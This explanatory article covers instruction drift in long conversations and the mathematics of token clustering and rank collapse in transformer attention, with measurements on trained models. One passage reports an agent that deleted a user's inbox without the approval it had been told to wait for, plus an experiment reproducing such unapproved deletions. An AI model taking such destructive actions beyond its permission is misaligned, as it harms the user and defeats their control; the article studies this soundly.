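# Token clustering in deep attention and the loss of instruction adherence over long contexts

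## How does a transformer read a long conversation?

Instruction drift is a decline in a language model's adherence to an instruction as a conversation goes on, while the instruction is still in the text the model receives. Suppose a developer begins every conversation with a chatbot with a line called the system prompt, which says "Always reply in French." The chatbot answers in French for a dozen exchanges. Then a user asks what tourists do in London, and it answers in English, although nobody has deleted or countermanded the line. Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) test cases like this in *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*. At each round of a conversation, they replace the user's message with a fixed question (for the French prompt, a question about London), and a language detector returns the probability that the reply is in French.

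Two bodies of work seem relevant to the problem. Mathematicians have proved that attention, the central operation in these models, can under certain conditions make the internal representations of different words more and more alike. Experimenters, mostly working separately, have measured how models handle instructions and facts in long inputs. Whether the growing similarity of representations explains why the French instruction gets lost depends on details of how the models work.

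### From a chat to one row of tokens

A language model takes text, split into tokens (words, fragments of words and punctuation marks), and assigns a probability to every possible next token. To produce a reply, software picks one token according to those probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the model again. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a design that *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced for machine translation.

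A transformer receives a conversation as a single row of tokens, although the screen shows separate speakers and turns. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a guide for programmers, says "The chat is still just a sequence of tokens". A template writes the messages out one after another, often with special marker tokens to show who is speaking. The system prompt usually comes first, followed by the user's messages and the model's replies in order. The model's next reply continues the row, so its own earlier replies are part of its input along with the user's messages. An instruction such as "Always reply in French" in the system prompt takes up perhaps five tokens near the start. After twenty exchanges, at 150 tokens a message, another 6,000 tokens follow it.

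### Inside a layer

The model looks up each token in a learned table and replaces it with a vector, or list of numbers. The 2017 transformer used 512 numbers per token, and large models use many more. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers (GPT-3, from 2020, has 96). Each layer adds its output to each token's vector. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total of the original vector and all the layer outputs so far the residual stream. Halfway up the stack, the vector at the position of "French" may hold much more than the meaning of that word, including information that earlier layers gathered from the tokens before it.

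Each layer has two working parts. Attention mainly carries information from one position to another, and the feed-forward network mainly transforms what is already at a position (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*).

Attention works as follows. From the vector at each position the layer computes three shorter vectors, by multiplying with three learned matrices. These are the query and the key, which serve for matching, and the value, which is the content that moves. To update position *i*, the layer compares the query *q* at *i* with the key *k* at each position *j* up to *i* and turns the results into shares:

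$$s_{ij} = \frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{\sum_{m \le i} e^{s_{im}}}$$

Here *d* is the number of entries in a query. The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results, so it is large when they point the same way. The formula on the right, the softmax, converts any set of scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. The number $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of attention that position *i* gives to position *j*. The layer multiplies each value by its weight, adds the products, multiplies the sum by another learned matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at *i*. Vaswani and colleagues divided by $\sqrt{d}$ because dot products of vectors with many entries tend to be large, and they suspected that large scores would leave almost no gradient through the softmax for training.

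A layer runs several such operations in parallel, called attention heads, each with its own matrices. The 2017 model had eight per layer. One head may put nearly all its weight on the preceding token while another puts it on the system prompt, so the amount of attention on the prompt varies by head and layer.

The sum in the formula stops at *i* because of the causal mask, which lets a token attend only to itself and to earlier tokens. The software enforces this by setting all other scores to minus infinity. The French prompt comes first, so nothing later in the conversation can change its tokens' vectors at any layer. The vector for "French" at layer 40, for example, is the same at the hundredth turn as at the first. If the prompt's vectors are hard to tell apart, they were so from the start, when the chatbot was still answering in French. As the conversation goes on, later positions can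 still differ in how much they take from the prompt and in what else they take in.

Matching queries to keys does not depend on word order, so designers have to supply it. In *Train Short, Test Long*, Press, Smith and Lewis (2021) proposed ALiBi, which subtracts from each score a penalty proportional to the distance between the two tokens, with a fixed slope for each head. In their eight-head models, the slopes range from 1/2 to 1/256, so the score for a prompt token 1,000 positions back is reduced by 500 in the steepest head and by about 4 in the shallowest.

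RoPE, or rotary position embedding, rotates pairs of entries in each query and key by an angle that grows with the token's position. The dot product of a query and a key then depends on position only through the distance between the two tokens (*Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, 2025). RoPE is now the most common choice for standard attention, according to *Attention Mechanisms Through the Lens of Numerical Methods* (2026).

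After attention, the feed-forward network multiplies each vector by a matrix, applies a simple nonlinear function and multiplies by a second matrix. It does this identically at every position and moves no information between positions. Normalisation steps rescale the vectors, which could otherwise grow without limit as each layer adds to them, to a standard size.

After the final layer, the model computes the probabilities for the next token from only the vector at the last position, so the French instruction can affect the next token only by influencing that vector. It can do this directly, when an attention head at the last position gives weight to the prompt. It can also do this indirectly, when the last position attends to tokens from an earlier reply whose vectors already contain information from the prompt.

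### Depth and length

A calculation with four tokens and invented dot products shows both routes. Suppose each query and key in a head has four entries, so $\sqrt{d}$ is 2, and the head compares the query of the last token, "London", with the keys of all four tokens.

| Token | Where it sits | Dot product | Score | $e^{\text{score}}$ | Attention weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| French | system prompt | 4 | 2 | 7.39 | 0.53 |
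| Hello | user's first turn | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.07 |
| Bonjour | model's first reply | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |
| London | user's latest turn | 2 | 1 | 2.72 | 0.20 |

The exponentials add up to 13.83, and dividing each one by that total gives its weight. Suppose the value is a single number, 1 for tokens that carry the notion "French" and 0 for the others. The head then writes 0.53 + 0.20 = 0.73 into the residual stream of "London". The 0.53 comes directly from the prompt, and the 0.20 comes from the prompt indirectly, through a reply in French.

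Suppose next that the conversation grows by four tokens, each with a score of 1. The total rises to 24.70, and the weight on "French" falls from 0.53 to 0.30, even though its key and score have not changed. If its score rose from 2 to 3, however, its weight would be 0.54. Training sets the scores, so we can't tell from this arithmetic what trained models do here.

That was a change in length, the number of tokens in the context. Depth is the number of layers a token passes through. A second layer repeats the calculation on the updated vectors. The vectors for "London" and "Bonjour" now both contain information from "French", so they have something in common that they lacked before. The mathematical results on rank collapse and token clustering concern what happens when a model repeats this mixing many times.

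We can picture the model's activity as a grid, with a column for every token and a row for every layer. A longer conversation adds columns but not rows. GPT-3 has 96 layers whether its input is ten tokens long or a thousand. Mathematicians' vocabulary can obscure this distinction. *A Mathematical Perspective on Transformers* (Geshkovski, Letrouit and colleagues, 2023) treats tokens as particles that move under one another's influence, and layers as successive moments in time. "Long time" in its theorems means many layers, with the number of tokens fixed. Such theorems therefore don't directly describe how a chatbot behaves at its fiftieth turn. Conversation length might still change how quickly an effect of depth appears, but showing that requires a separate argument.

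### Instructions that are present and instructions that are gone

All of this assumes that the system prompt is still in the row of tokens. In long sessions an instruction can also disappear from the row, which looks much the same to the user as the model failing to follow an instruction that is still there.

Every model has a context window, the maximum number of tokens it can take in. When a session nears this limit, the surrounding software has to make room. It may drop the oldest messages or use compaction, which Anthropic's *Compaction overview* describes as replacing older turns with a summary that the model writes. Whether an instruction survives depends on where it appeared. *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) examines a set-up in which the software carries the system prompt over into the fresh context, but rules in the first user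 message survive only if the summary restates them. On one programming benchmark, the first summary lost about one rule in three.

Fortune (2026) reported that in February 2026 an agent (a model that acts through software tools) deleted the entire inbox of Summer Yue, who works on AI safety at Meta. Yue had asked it to suggest emails for deletion and to do nothing until told. Simon Willison quotes Yue's explanation on his weblog: "During the compaction, it lost my original instruction".

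*Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) turned the incident into an experiment. An agent went through an inbox under the same kind of instruction in 100 sessions and deleted nothing before compaction. The compaction summary dropped the instruction in 75 sessions and kept it in 25. The agent then deleted emails without approval in 28 of the 75 sessions (37%) and 2 of the 25 (8%). When the researchers restated the instruction in the first message after compaction, the agent still broke it in 13 of 100 sessions. These 13 failures happened with the instruction present, and distance is unlikely to have caused them, since the context had just been cut down and the instruction was in the latest user message.

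Attention heads give weight only to tokens in the input sequence, so a model can't attend to an instruction that is no longer there. Anyone diagnosing drift should therefore first check the exact input the model received at the turn where it failed, not just the visible chat log. *Compaction*, a manual page for the UK AI Security Institute's testing software, explains that compaction there changes only the model's input, while the stored history keeps every message. A user could find the instruction in that history and wrongly conclude that the model had it too. In the French chatbot example, by contrast, the instruction is in the system prompt, which is still in the context.

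### What a full explanation needs

Showing that the French chatbot slips into English because its token vectors have clustered would require a theorem that applies to the model, measurements inside trained models that match the theorem, and an intervention that changes the behaviour.

Geshkovski and colleagues prove their theorem for an idealised transformer. It keeps attention and normalisation but leaves out the feed-forward layers and the causal mask, so every token attends to every other. It has a single attention head, and its query, key and value matrices all equal the identity, so they change nothing. Because of each of these simplifications, the result may not carry over to a working chatbot. Some simplifications can be checked against trained models. For example, the idealised transformer treats normalisation as a uniform rescaling, and in the trained language model ALBERT XLarge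 v2 the learned multipliers are nearly uniform, with a mean of 0.44 and a standard deviation of 0.008.

Measuring an effect of depth means comparing token vectors from layer to layer, while measuring an effect of length means tracking the same layer as the conversation grows. Li and colleagues, for example, add up the attention weights that the newest token gives to all the tokens of the system prompt, which yields a number between 0 and 1 for each head, and track it from turn to turn. Even if such a measure closely matched the loss of instruction adherence, something else could be the cause. As a conversation grows, the topic shifts, and the user's style and the model's own replies accumulate in the context. Any of these could change along with the measured quantity and be responsible for the loss.

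Barez and colleagues set out the usual standard: a mechanism is necessary for a behaviour if disabling it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient if it can reproduce the behaviour when the rest of the model is running on substituted activity. To test whether weak attention to the prompt causes the French chatbot's drift, one could hold the conversation fixed, raise the attention weights on the prompt and see whether the French comes back. One could also lower the weights in a short conversation and see whether English appears. Both tests need a control, such as the same change applied to an unrelated stretch of text. Even with a control, the return of French would be weaker evidence than it looks, because extra weight on the prompt might overpower a different cause of the drift. It would also be ambiguous if lowering the weights had no effect. Many behaviours run through redundant pathways,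 and a model cut off from its prompt might keep answering in French because its earlier French replies are still in the context.

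## Why does repeated attention make tokens alike?

An attention head outputs a weighted average, and repeated averaging tends to even out differences. For example, two tokens might have vectors that are single numbers, 1 and 0. Each layer replaces each token's number with an average that gives weight 0.7 to its own number and 0.3 to the other's. After one layer the numbers are 0.7 and 0.3, and after two they are 0.58 and 0.42. Every layer multiplies the difference by 0.4, so after ten layers it is about 0.0001.

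A transformer's layers add their output to the old vector instead of replacing it. If each new number is half the average and half the old number, each layer multiplies the difference between the two numbers by 0.7, leaving about 0.03 of it after ten layers. The halving stands in for normalisation. Without it, adding the averages to the old numbers, 1 and 0, would give 1.7 and 0.3. The difference would grow from 1 to 1.4, but the mean would double from 0.5 to 1, so the difference relative to the mean would still fall to 0.7 of what it was.

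Other parts of a real model can counteract the averaging. When vectors have many entries, a value matrix or a feed-forward network can move two tokens apart by stretching the direction in which they differ more than the direction they share. The attention weights also change as the tokens change. A proof that tokens become alike therefore needs assumptions about the weights, and the known theorems make quite different assumptions.

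### Attention without the residual stream

Dong, Cordonnier and Loukas (2021), in *Attention is not all you need*, studied attention-only networks, with no residual stream or feed-forward layers. To measure how different the tokens are, they find the single vector that best fits all the token vectors and subtract it from each. They call what remains the residual, which is unrelated to the residual stream. If the residual is zero, all tokens have the same vector.

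Write $R_0$ for the residual of the input and $R_L$ for the residual after *L* layers. Dong and colleagues prove that

$$\|R_L\| \le \left(\frac{4bH}{\sqrt{d}}\right)^{\frac{3^L-1}{2}} \|R_0\|^{3^L}$$

where *H* is the number of heads per layer and *d* the number of entries in a query. The number *b* caps the weights: in every head, the size of the combined query-key matrix times the size of the combined value-output matrix must not exceed *b*. The bars denote a measure of size that combines the largest row total and the largest column total of absolute values.

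Suppose the fraction in brackets is just below 1. An initial residual of 0.5 then falls to at most 0.125 after one layer, 0.002 after two and less than 0.00000001 after three. Dong and colleagues call the convergence doubly exponential because the exponent $3^L$ grows exponentially with depth. But an initial residual of 2 gives bounds of about 8 after one layer and 512 after two, which don't show that the residual shrinks. The theorem guarantees collapse only when $4bH < \sqrt{d}$ and the tokens start out fairly similar, though in their experiments collapse also happened well outside these conditions.

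The tokens converge this fast because their attention weights become alike as they do. In the example above, the weights stayed at 0.7 and 0.3. In a real head, the scores are computed from the tokens, each of which is the shared vector plus its own residual. The softmax depends only on differences between scores, so any part of a token's scores that is the same for every key drops out. The remainder is a pattern common to all tokens plus a product of two residuals. If the residuals halve, this product falls to a quarter. As it vanishes, all tokens use the same weights and so receive the same average. The values contribute a third factor, because only their residuals can make the outputs differ. One layer therefore roughly cubes the residual, whereas fixed weights only multiply it by a constant.

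A residual stream can prevent this collapse. Dong and colleagues expand the network's output into a sum over paths, where a path either goes through one head at each layer or skips the layer. One path skips every layer and delivers the input unchanged. They prove that infinitely many settings of the weights keep the residual from shrinking at any depth. Their simplest example sets every value matrix to zero, so attention adds nothing. No general theorem of collapse can therefore hold for networks with a residual stream, but the proof doesn't show whether trained weights avoid collapse. They leave a tight lower bound as an open problem.

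Feed-forward layers have a weaker effect in that analysis. They multiply the fraction in the bound by λ, the largest factor by which a feed-forward layer can stretch the distance between two inputs. If λ is large enough, the fraction exceeds 1 and the bound no longer guarantees collapse. This allows for slower collapse but doesn't prove it, because a looser upper bound doesn't show that the residual stays large. Normalisation doesn't help prevent collapse in this setting, because rescaling the entries of identical vectors leaves them identical.

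Dong and colleagues also ran three language models, BERT, ALBERT and XLNet, on 32 passages of 128 tokens from Wikipedia biographies. When they removed the skip connections (the additions that create the residual stream), the tokens in all three models quickly became alike, both before and after training. Restoring the feed-forward layers alone didn't seem to help. They caution against drawing strong conclusions from that result, because without skip connections the feed-forward layers receive inputs unlike those in training.

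A further test used small transformers trained on three tasks, such as sorting letters, and kept only the paths of a given length. Paths through a single head reached accuracies above 0.6 on every task, while longer paths did little better than guessing. An instruction that reaches the last token through an earlier reply must pass through at least two heads. If long paths were as weak in a chatbot, this indirect route would carry little of the instruction, but the models in the test had only six layers and two or three heads per layer.

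### Tokens on a sphere

The idealised transformer of Geshkovski and colleagues, with its single head and identity matrices, keeps the residual stream. Normalisation gives every vector length 1, so each token is a point on a sphere. Each layer moves the point a little towards a weighted average of all the points. If we treat depth as a continuous time *t*, token *i* moves according to

$$\frac{dx_i}{dt} = P_i\left(\sum_{j=1}^{n} a_{ij}\,x_j\right), \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}}{\sum_{m=1}^{n} e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_m}}$$

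Here *n* is the number of tokens, and $P_i$ removes the part of the average that points along $x_i$. The remaining motion is perpendicular to $x_i$, which keeps the token on the sphere.

The inverse temperature β sets how strongly the attention weights favour tokens that point in similar directions. A token's attention weight on itself is $e^{\beta}$ times its weight on a token at right angles to it. This ratio is 1 at β = 0, 2.7 at β = 1, and about 8,100 at β = 9. In a trained model, the typical size of the queries and keys, together with the division by $\sqrt{d}$, determines the effective β.

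*The Mean-Field Dynamics of Transformers* (Rigollet, 2025) states the main theorem for any fixed number of tokens, any β ≥ 0 and vectors with at least three entries. From almost every starting arrangement, all tokens converge to a single point as depth goes to infinity. A separate proof covers vectors with two entries. The exceptions are arrangements that a random choice would hit with probability zero, such as two tokens at exactly opposite points. Each pulls the other straight through the centre of the sphere, so neither moves along the surface. If either is moved slightly, they come together.

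The proof uses an energy that sums $e^{\beta\, x_i\cdot x_j}$ over all pairs of tokens. This energy never falls as the tokens move, and it is largest when they all coincide. The tokens can come to rest in other arrangements, but in each of these, moving them in some direction would still raise the energy. Only exceptional starting points lead to such arrangements.

The theorem fixes the number of tokens and then lets depth grow, and the order of these limits matters. Rigollet reports a proof that infinitely many tokens converge to one point when β is small. When β is large, a counterexample on the circle may end in several clusters.

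The main theorem describes the tokens' final state but not how fast they reach it. Geshkovski and colleagues prove that if all tokens start in the same half of the sphere, their distance to the final point shrinks exponentially. Randomly placed tokens meet this condition if their vectors have at least as many entries as there are tokens. With 512 entries, 512 random tokens always fit into some half of the sphere, 1,024 fit half the time, and 2,048 practically never do. The exponential result therefore may not cover a long conversation, although the main theorem still applies.

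Exponential convergence can still be very slow. The time scale in the proof is $2n e^{2\beta}$, or about 44 million for 1,000 tokens and β = 5. If a unit of time is roughly one layer, the tokens in a 96-layer model might hardly move towards the final cluster. This time scale is a worst case, and the actual motion can be much faster.

The placement of normalisation also affects how fast tokens cluster. The sphere model rescales the token itself after each layer. GPT and LLaMA models normalise the copy of the vector that enters the layer, so the vector in the residual stream can keep growing. Rigollet compares the two designs for tokens that all start at the same angle to one another, tracking the gap between 1 and the cosine of that angle. In the first design, the gap eventually shrinks like $e^{-2t}$. In the second, each layer adds an output of about the same length to a vector whose length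 grows in proportion to *t*. The turning therefore slows in the same proportion, and the gap shrinks only like $1/t^2$. Ignoring constants, at *t* = 50 the gap would be around $10^{-44}$ in the first design and 0.0004 in the second.

### Why several clusters can last

For two tokens at right angles, the equation of motion gives the cosine between them a growth rate of $2/(e^{\beta}+1)$, which is 0.54 per unit of time at β = 1 but only 0.00025 at β = 9. Tokens that are already close merge quickly even at large β. At large β, tokens therefore first gather into several tight groups, which then hardly move. Mathematicians call these groups metastable because they last a long time but are not the final state.

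Geshkovski, Koubbi and colleagues (2024), in *Dynamic metastability in the self-attention model*, turned this into a theorem. The tokens must start in groups that are narrow compared with the distances between them. Let ε measure the width of a group (it must be below 1/16), and let α be the largest dot product between tokens of different groups, with each group widened to 2ε. The theorem also requires

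$$1 - \alpha - 8\varepsilon > \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{2n^2}{\varepsilon}$$

Each group then contracts until its members are exponentially close together, and all tokens stay near their group at least until time

$$T = \frac{\varepsilon}{n}\,e^{(1-\alpha)\beta}$$

The guaranteed time grows exponentially with β because a token gives members of other groups only about $e^{-(1-\alpha)\beta}$ of the weight it gives its own. With 100 tokens, ε = 0.01 and α = 0.2, the guaranteed time is about 49,000 at β = 25 and 2.6 million at β = 30. The pull of many distant tokens adds up, so the guaranteed time falls as the number of tokens *n* rises, and the condition requires β to grow with the logarithm of *n*.

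The groups can also last when β is much smaller. In one simulation with five tokens on a circle and β = 4, two groups had formed by about *t* = 9 and were still separate at about *t* = 356. If each layer counts as one unit of time, GPT-3's 96 layers would end at *t* = 96, with the tokens still in two groups. This conversion is rough, because how far a layer moves a token depends on the size of the value matrices.

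Rigollet describes a result for very large β in which clusters merge in pairs. The two closest clusters move toward each other while all others stay practically still, because the pull between clusters depends exponentially on how close they are. The energy stays level for long stretches and jumps at each merger.

None of this explains how the groups first form. Bruno, Pasqualotto and Agazzi (2024), in *Emergence of meta-stable clustering in mean-field transformer models*, start with *N* tokens scattered at random and use a simplified version of the equation without the softmax denominator. The scatter is slightly uneven, by order $1/\sqrt{N}$, and attention amplifies the unevenness. On a circle, the fastest-growing pattern has on the order of $\sqrt{\beta}$ bumps. They prove that this pattern persists for a time of order $\ln N$, and in their simulations each bump contracts into a cluster.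 However, the clusters in their proof are too loose to satisfy the starting condition of the metastability theorem, so the two results together don't prove that a random start leads to long-lived clusters.

### The causal case

In the sphere results so far, every token attends to every other. A chatbot's causal mask changes the outcome by limiting each token to itself and the tokens before it. If three tokens start with the values 1, 0 and 0, and each averages equally over the tokens it can attend to, the values become (1, 0.5, 0.33) after one layer, then (1, 0.75, 0.61), then (1, 0.88, 0.79). The first token can attend only to itself, so it never changes and the others move towards it. Without the mask, all three would be 0.33 after one layer.

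Later tokens take more layers to approach the first token's value. If the first token has value 1 and the next 999 have value 0, the last token's value is 0.001 after one layer and about 0.0075 after two.

Complete collapse would erase everything after the first token, including the instruction in the system prompt. The first token of the French chatbot's input is perhaps "Always", or a marker that opens the conversation. "French" comes later, so it too would converge to that first token.

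Karagodin, Polyanskiy and Rigollet (2024), in *Clustering in Causal Attention Masking*, proved a general version on the sphere. The value matrix must be the identity, but the query and key matrices can be anything, as long as they are the same in every layer. From almost every start, all tokens converge to the first token's starting position. The energy argument fails under a causal mask, so the proof takes the tokens in order. Once the earlier tokens have gathered at one point, the next token has only that point to move towards. The proof needs only attention weights that are positive and vary smoothly, so the choice of query and key matrices doesn't change where the tokens converge. It does affect how long they take, but the theorem doesn't give a rate.

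Here, too, several clusters can last for a long time. In a simulation with 200 tokens on a circle and β = 64, Karagodin and colleagues saw seven clusters at *t* = 150, which had barely moved by *t* = 500. The centres tend to be tokens that start at least several times $1/\sqrt{\beta}$ away from every earlier token. Earlier tokens barely pull on such a token, so it stays in place and later tokens gather around it. Karagodin and colleagues prove that these centres stay still for a long time, but have not proved that the centres attract the other tokens before starting to drift.

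Early tokens have few predecessors, so they qualify as cluster centres more easily. If a chatbot behaved like this model, distinctive words in the system prompt would be likely centres, and clustering would make later tokens more like the prompt. This is hard to reconcile with the simple explanation that clustering makes a chatbot forget its instructions. However, the argument assumes that the value matrix is the identity, which isn't true in trained models.

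Other value matrices can themselves determine where tokens end up. An eigenvector is a direction that a matrix stretches without turning, and its eigenvalue is the factor by which the matrix stretches it. Suppose all the eigenvalues are positive and different, and ξ is the direction with the largest one. A token's attention to itself then turns it towards ξ or the opposite point −ξ, depending on which side it started on. Karagodin and colleagues conjecture that all tokens end in these two clusters. If the largest eigenvalue is negative, they expect the tokens to repel one another and spread out into clouds. They found attention heads of this kind in the trained model ALBERT.

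Nguyen, Do and colleagues (2026) proved part of the two-cluster conjecture in *Two-Clustering Regime of Token Dynamics in Causal Attention* and extended it to weights that change from layer to layer. They assume that the value matrix is symmetric, with distinct eigenvalues and the same eigenvectors in every layer. The query and key matrices must not mix ξ with other directions, and their pull in those directions must not be much stronger than along ξ. All the weights must converge as depth grows, and the value matrix's largest eigenvalue must remain positive.

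The formal theorem is narrower than the claim that all tokens form two clusters, because it assumes that every token except the last converges to ξ or −ξ. It then shows that the last token, apart from exceptional trajectories, repeatedly comes arbitrarily close to one of those points as depth increases, though it could move away in between. For fixed query and key matrices, a companion theorem shows that the last token converges to some point, provided that the earlier tokens' remaining errors shrink faster than its own sideways component. When both theorems apply, that point must be ξ or −ξ.

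Nguyen and colleagues also show that the conjecture can't extend to negative eigenvalues in general. In their two-token counterexample, the second token converges to neither point for a whole range of starting positions. They acknowledge that trained transformers are unlikely to meet their assumptions exactly. In one simulation with randomly chosen weights, 64 tokens formed two opposite clusters, but the network had 5,000 layers.

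The table compares the assumptions. In every row except the first, the model has one head and no feed-forward layers, and its vectors lie on a sphere.

| Source | Mask | Main assumptions | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dong and colleagues | None | No residual stream; small weights; tokens fairly similar at the start | Differences shrink doubly exponentially with depth |
| Rigollet, main theorem | None | Query, key and value matrices are the identity; fixed number of tokens; almost every start | One cluster at infinite depth |
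| Geshkovski and colleagues, metastability | None | The same matrices; tokens start in well-separated groups; large β | The groups last for a time exponential in β |
| Karagodin and colleagues | Causal | Value matrix is the identity; any queries and keys, the same in every layer; almost every start | All tokens converge to the first token's starting position |
| Nguyen and colleagues | Causal | Symmetric value matrix with fixed eigenvectors and a positive largest eigenvalue; restricted queries and keys; earlier tokens already converged | The next token keeps returning to one of two opposite points, with exceptions |

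### Rank collapse, oversmoothing and clustering

These three terms refer to different things, though researchers sometimes use them interchangeably. The rank of a set of vectors is the number of independent directions needed to build them all. Rank collapse is the limit in which the rank falls to one, so that all token vectors are identical or multiples of one vector. Dong and colleagues prove the strict version, in which the vectors are identical. Nguyen and colleagues use the term more loosely, for any collapse onto a space of few dimensions.

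Oversmoothing is the gradual loss of differences between tokens through repeated averaging, and it can be well under way while the rank is unchanged. For example, the vectors (1, 0) and (0.99, 0.01) are nearly equal, but together they still have rank two. So it makes more sense to measure how far apart the tokens are at a given layer than to compute their exact rank.

Tokens cluster when they gather into one or a few tight groups. Three tokens at (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1) form two clusters, and their rank is two, so there is no rank collapse. Metastable clusters are often like this, with tokens almost indistinguishable within each group while the groups stay well apart. Three tokens at (1, 0), (1, 0) and (−1, 0), the arrangement in the two-cluster conjecture, also form two clusters, but their rank is one.

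The last case can be easy to miss when checking a trained model for collapse. Suppose 50 tokens sit at ξ and 50 at −ξ. The average cosine between pairs of tokens is then about −0.01, nearly the same as for random vectors. The residual of Dong and colleagues is also large, because the single vector that best fits all the tokens is zero. By both measures the tokens would look as varied as ever, although they now differ at most in sign.

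## Do trained models collapse in this way?

Trained language models show part of the collapse that the theorems predict. Their token vectors usually point in more similar directions at deeper layers, but they don't merge into one vector. *On the Role of Attention Masks and LayerNorm in Transformers* (Wu, Ajorlou and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT, GPT-2, T5 and ALBERT on 3,000 Wikipedia excerpts of 128 tokens each. In all four models, the token vectors largely kept their full rank, while the average cosine between them rose with depth. This average ignores the sign of the cosine, so two clusters pointing in opposite directions would also count as similar.

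Exact rank is a coarse measure, so many researchers use effective rank, which is computed from the singular values $\sigma_i$. Each singular value measures how far a set of vectors extends along one of its main directions.

$$p_i = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sum_j \sigma_j}, \qquad \text{effective rank} = \exp\left(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\right)$$

The result is 1 if all the vectors lie on one line through the origin, and 10 if they extend equally in ten directions.

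*ShiftRAG* (2026) reports this measure for four newer models: Gemma 2 9B, Mistral 7B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. Effective rank fell or stayed low in the deeper layers, while the covariance between different tokens' vectors generally rose. *On the Role of Hidden States of Modern Hopfield Network in Transformer* (2025) found a partial collapse in GPT-2 Medium. One group of tokens had a cosine similarity of 1 with each other, while the rest stayed apart.

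Only some trained models smooth their tokens with depth. *Setting the Record Straight on Transformer Oversmoothing* (Dovonon, Bronstein and Kusner, 2024) found that token similarity rose and fell from layer to layer in Crammed BERT, a language model. Several image models became smoother with depth, but a small one trained on the CIFAR images became less smooth.

### Why a high cosine need not mean lost information

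Suppose two tokens have the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1). Their cosine similarity is 0.98, so they look almost identical, but this is because they share a large first entry. Subtracting their mean, (10, 0), leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1), which point in opposite directions. A later layer can still tell the tokens apart by reading only the second entry.

The choice of measure can therefore decide whether a model seems to have collapsed. For 500 token vectors of equal length in which every pair has a cosine of 0.95, the formula above gives an effective rank of about 280, because the small differences between the vectors extend in hundreds of directions. Some researchers square the singular values first, which gives the largest one more weight and lowers the effective rank of the same vectors to about 1.7.

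*How much do contextualized representations encode long-range context?* (Sun and Hsieh, 2024) compares each cosine with the average for unrelated tokens in the same layer. A cosine of 0.95 indicates a close match if that average is 0.3, but a poor match if it is 0.99. For the same reason, *Representation Collapse in Sequential Post-Training of Large Language Models* (2026) reports average cosines before and after subtracting the mean.

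A single very long vector can also make a whole layer look collapsed. In many models the vector of the first token, often a special marker for the start of the text, grows to hundreds or thousands of times the usual length. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, prove that this alone forces the measured rank down. Let *M* be the squared length of the first vector and *R* the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The largest singular value then satisfies

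$$\sigma_1^2 \ge M + \alpha R$$

where α, between 0 and 1, measures how well the other vectors line up with the first. Suppose the first vector has length 1,000 and another 1,000 tokens have length 1. One direction then accounts for at least 99.9% of the total squared length, even if those 1,000 tokens are all at right angles to each other.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues tested this in Llama 3 8B by deleting what the first layer's feed-forward network adds to the first token. They measured the entropy of the squared singular values, which is close to zero when one direction dominates. The entropy normally dropped to 0.02, but after the deletion it stayed at 0.4 to 0.5. Similar interventions also prevented the drop in other models, though some needed deletions at several layers. The low rank of the middle layers in these models is therefore mostly due to the length of one token's vector,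 so it doesn't show that the tokens of a system prompt have become alike.

### Looking for metastable clusters

A study on the forum LessWrong tested the clustering theory of Geshkovski and colleagues on the GPT-2 family, ALBERT and BERT. It used nine inputs of up to about 512 tokens, including a letter, code and a passage of the Iliad. One write-up of the study, *Do Metastable Token Clusters Exist in Trained Transformers?*, reports the share of token pairs with a cosine similarity above 0.9.

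| Model | Weights | Depth | Share of pairs above 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Trained | 12 layers | 0.87–0.97 |
| GPT-2 large and XL | Trained | 36 and 48 layers | 0.01–0.16 |
| GPT-2 large | Random | 36 layers | About 0.75 |
| ALBERT-base | Trained | 12 layers, as in training | About 0 |
| ALBERT-base | Trained | Up to 48 layers | About 1 |
| ALBERT-base | Random | About 3 layers | 1 |

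ALBERT applies the same layer repeatedly, so researchers can run it deeper than it ran in training. The trained ALBERT-base collapsed only past its normal depth, while the same model with random weights collapsed almost at once. This suggests that the architecture pulls tokens together and that training counteracts the pull. GPT-2 small is an exception, but its high similarity figures may reflect a direction that its tokens share, because the study didn't subtract the mean.

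The other write-up, *transformers resist their own architecture*, looked for clusters with an algorithm that can leave tokens unassigned. In trained models, it found about 50 clusters containing roughly half the tokens. For an input of 450 tokens, that comes to four or five tokens per cluster. The algorithm counted even a pair of neighbouring tokens as a cluster, so some of the clusters may be accidental.

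The groups also seemed to persist across layers. A standard measure of how closely the pattern of similarities in one layer matches that in the next stayed close to 1 in all models. This is weaker evidence of metastability than it seems, because each layer only adds to the residual stream, so neighbouring layers would resemble each other anyway. Tracking individual clusters is a more direct test. When ALBERT-base was run to 48 layers on a Wikipedia paragraph, there were 287 clusters and 57 mergers by a provisional count. The clusters lasted about 5 layers on average and 27 at most.

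Trained models depart most clearly from the theory in their energy, which in the idealised transformer can only rise as tokens approach one another. In every trained model and for every input tested, the energy fell at some layer, so some tokens must have moved apart. In the models with random weights, it generally rose steadily. The study suggests that the likely cause is negative eigenvalues in the trained value matrices, which would make tokens repel one another, but it hasn't yet tested this explanation.

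The two write-ups give effective ranks that seem to conflict, about 1.6 for GPT-2 small in one and about 250 for trained models generally in the other. The lower figure comes from vectors at their original lengths, so a very long first-token vector could account for it.

### Residual connections

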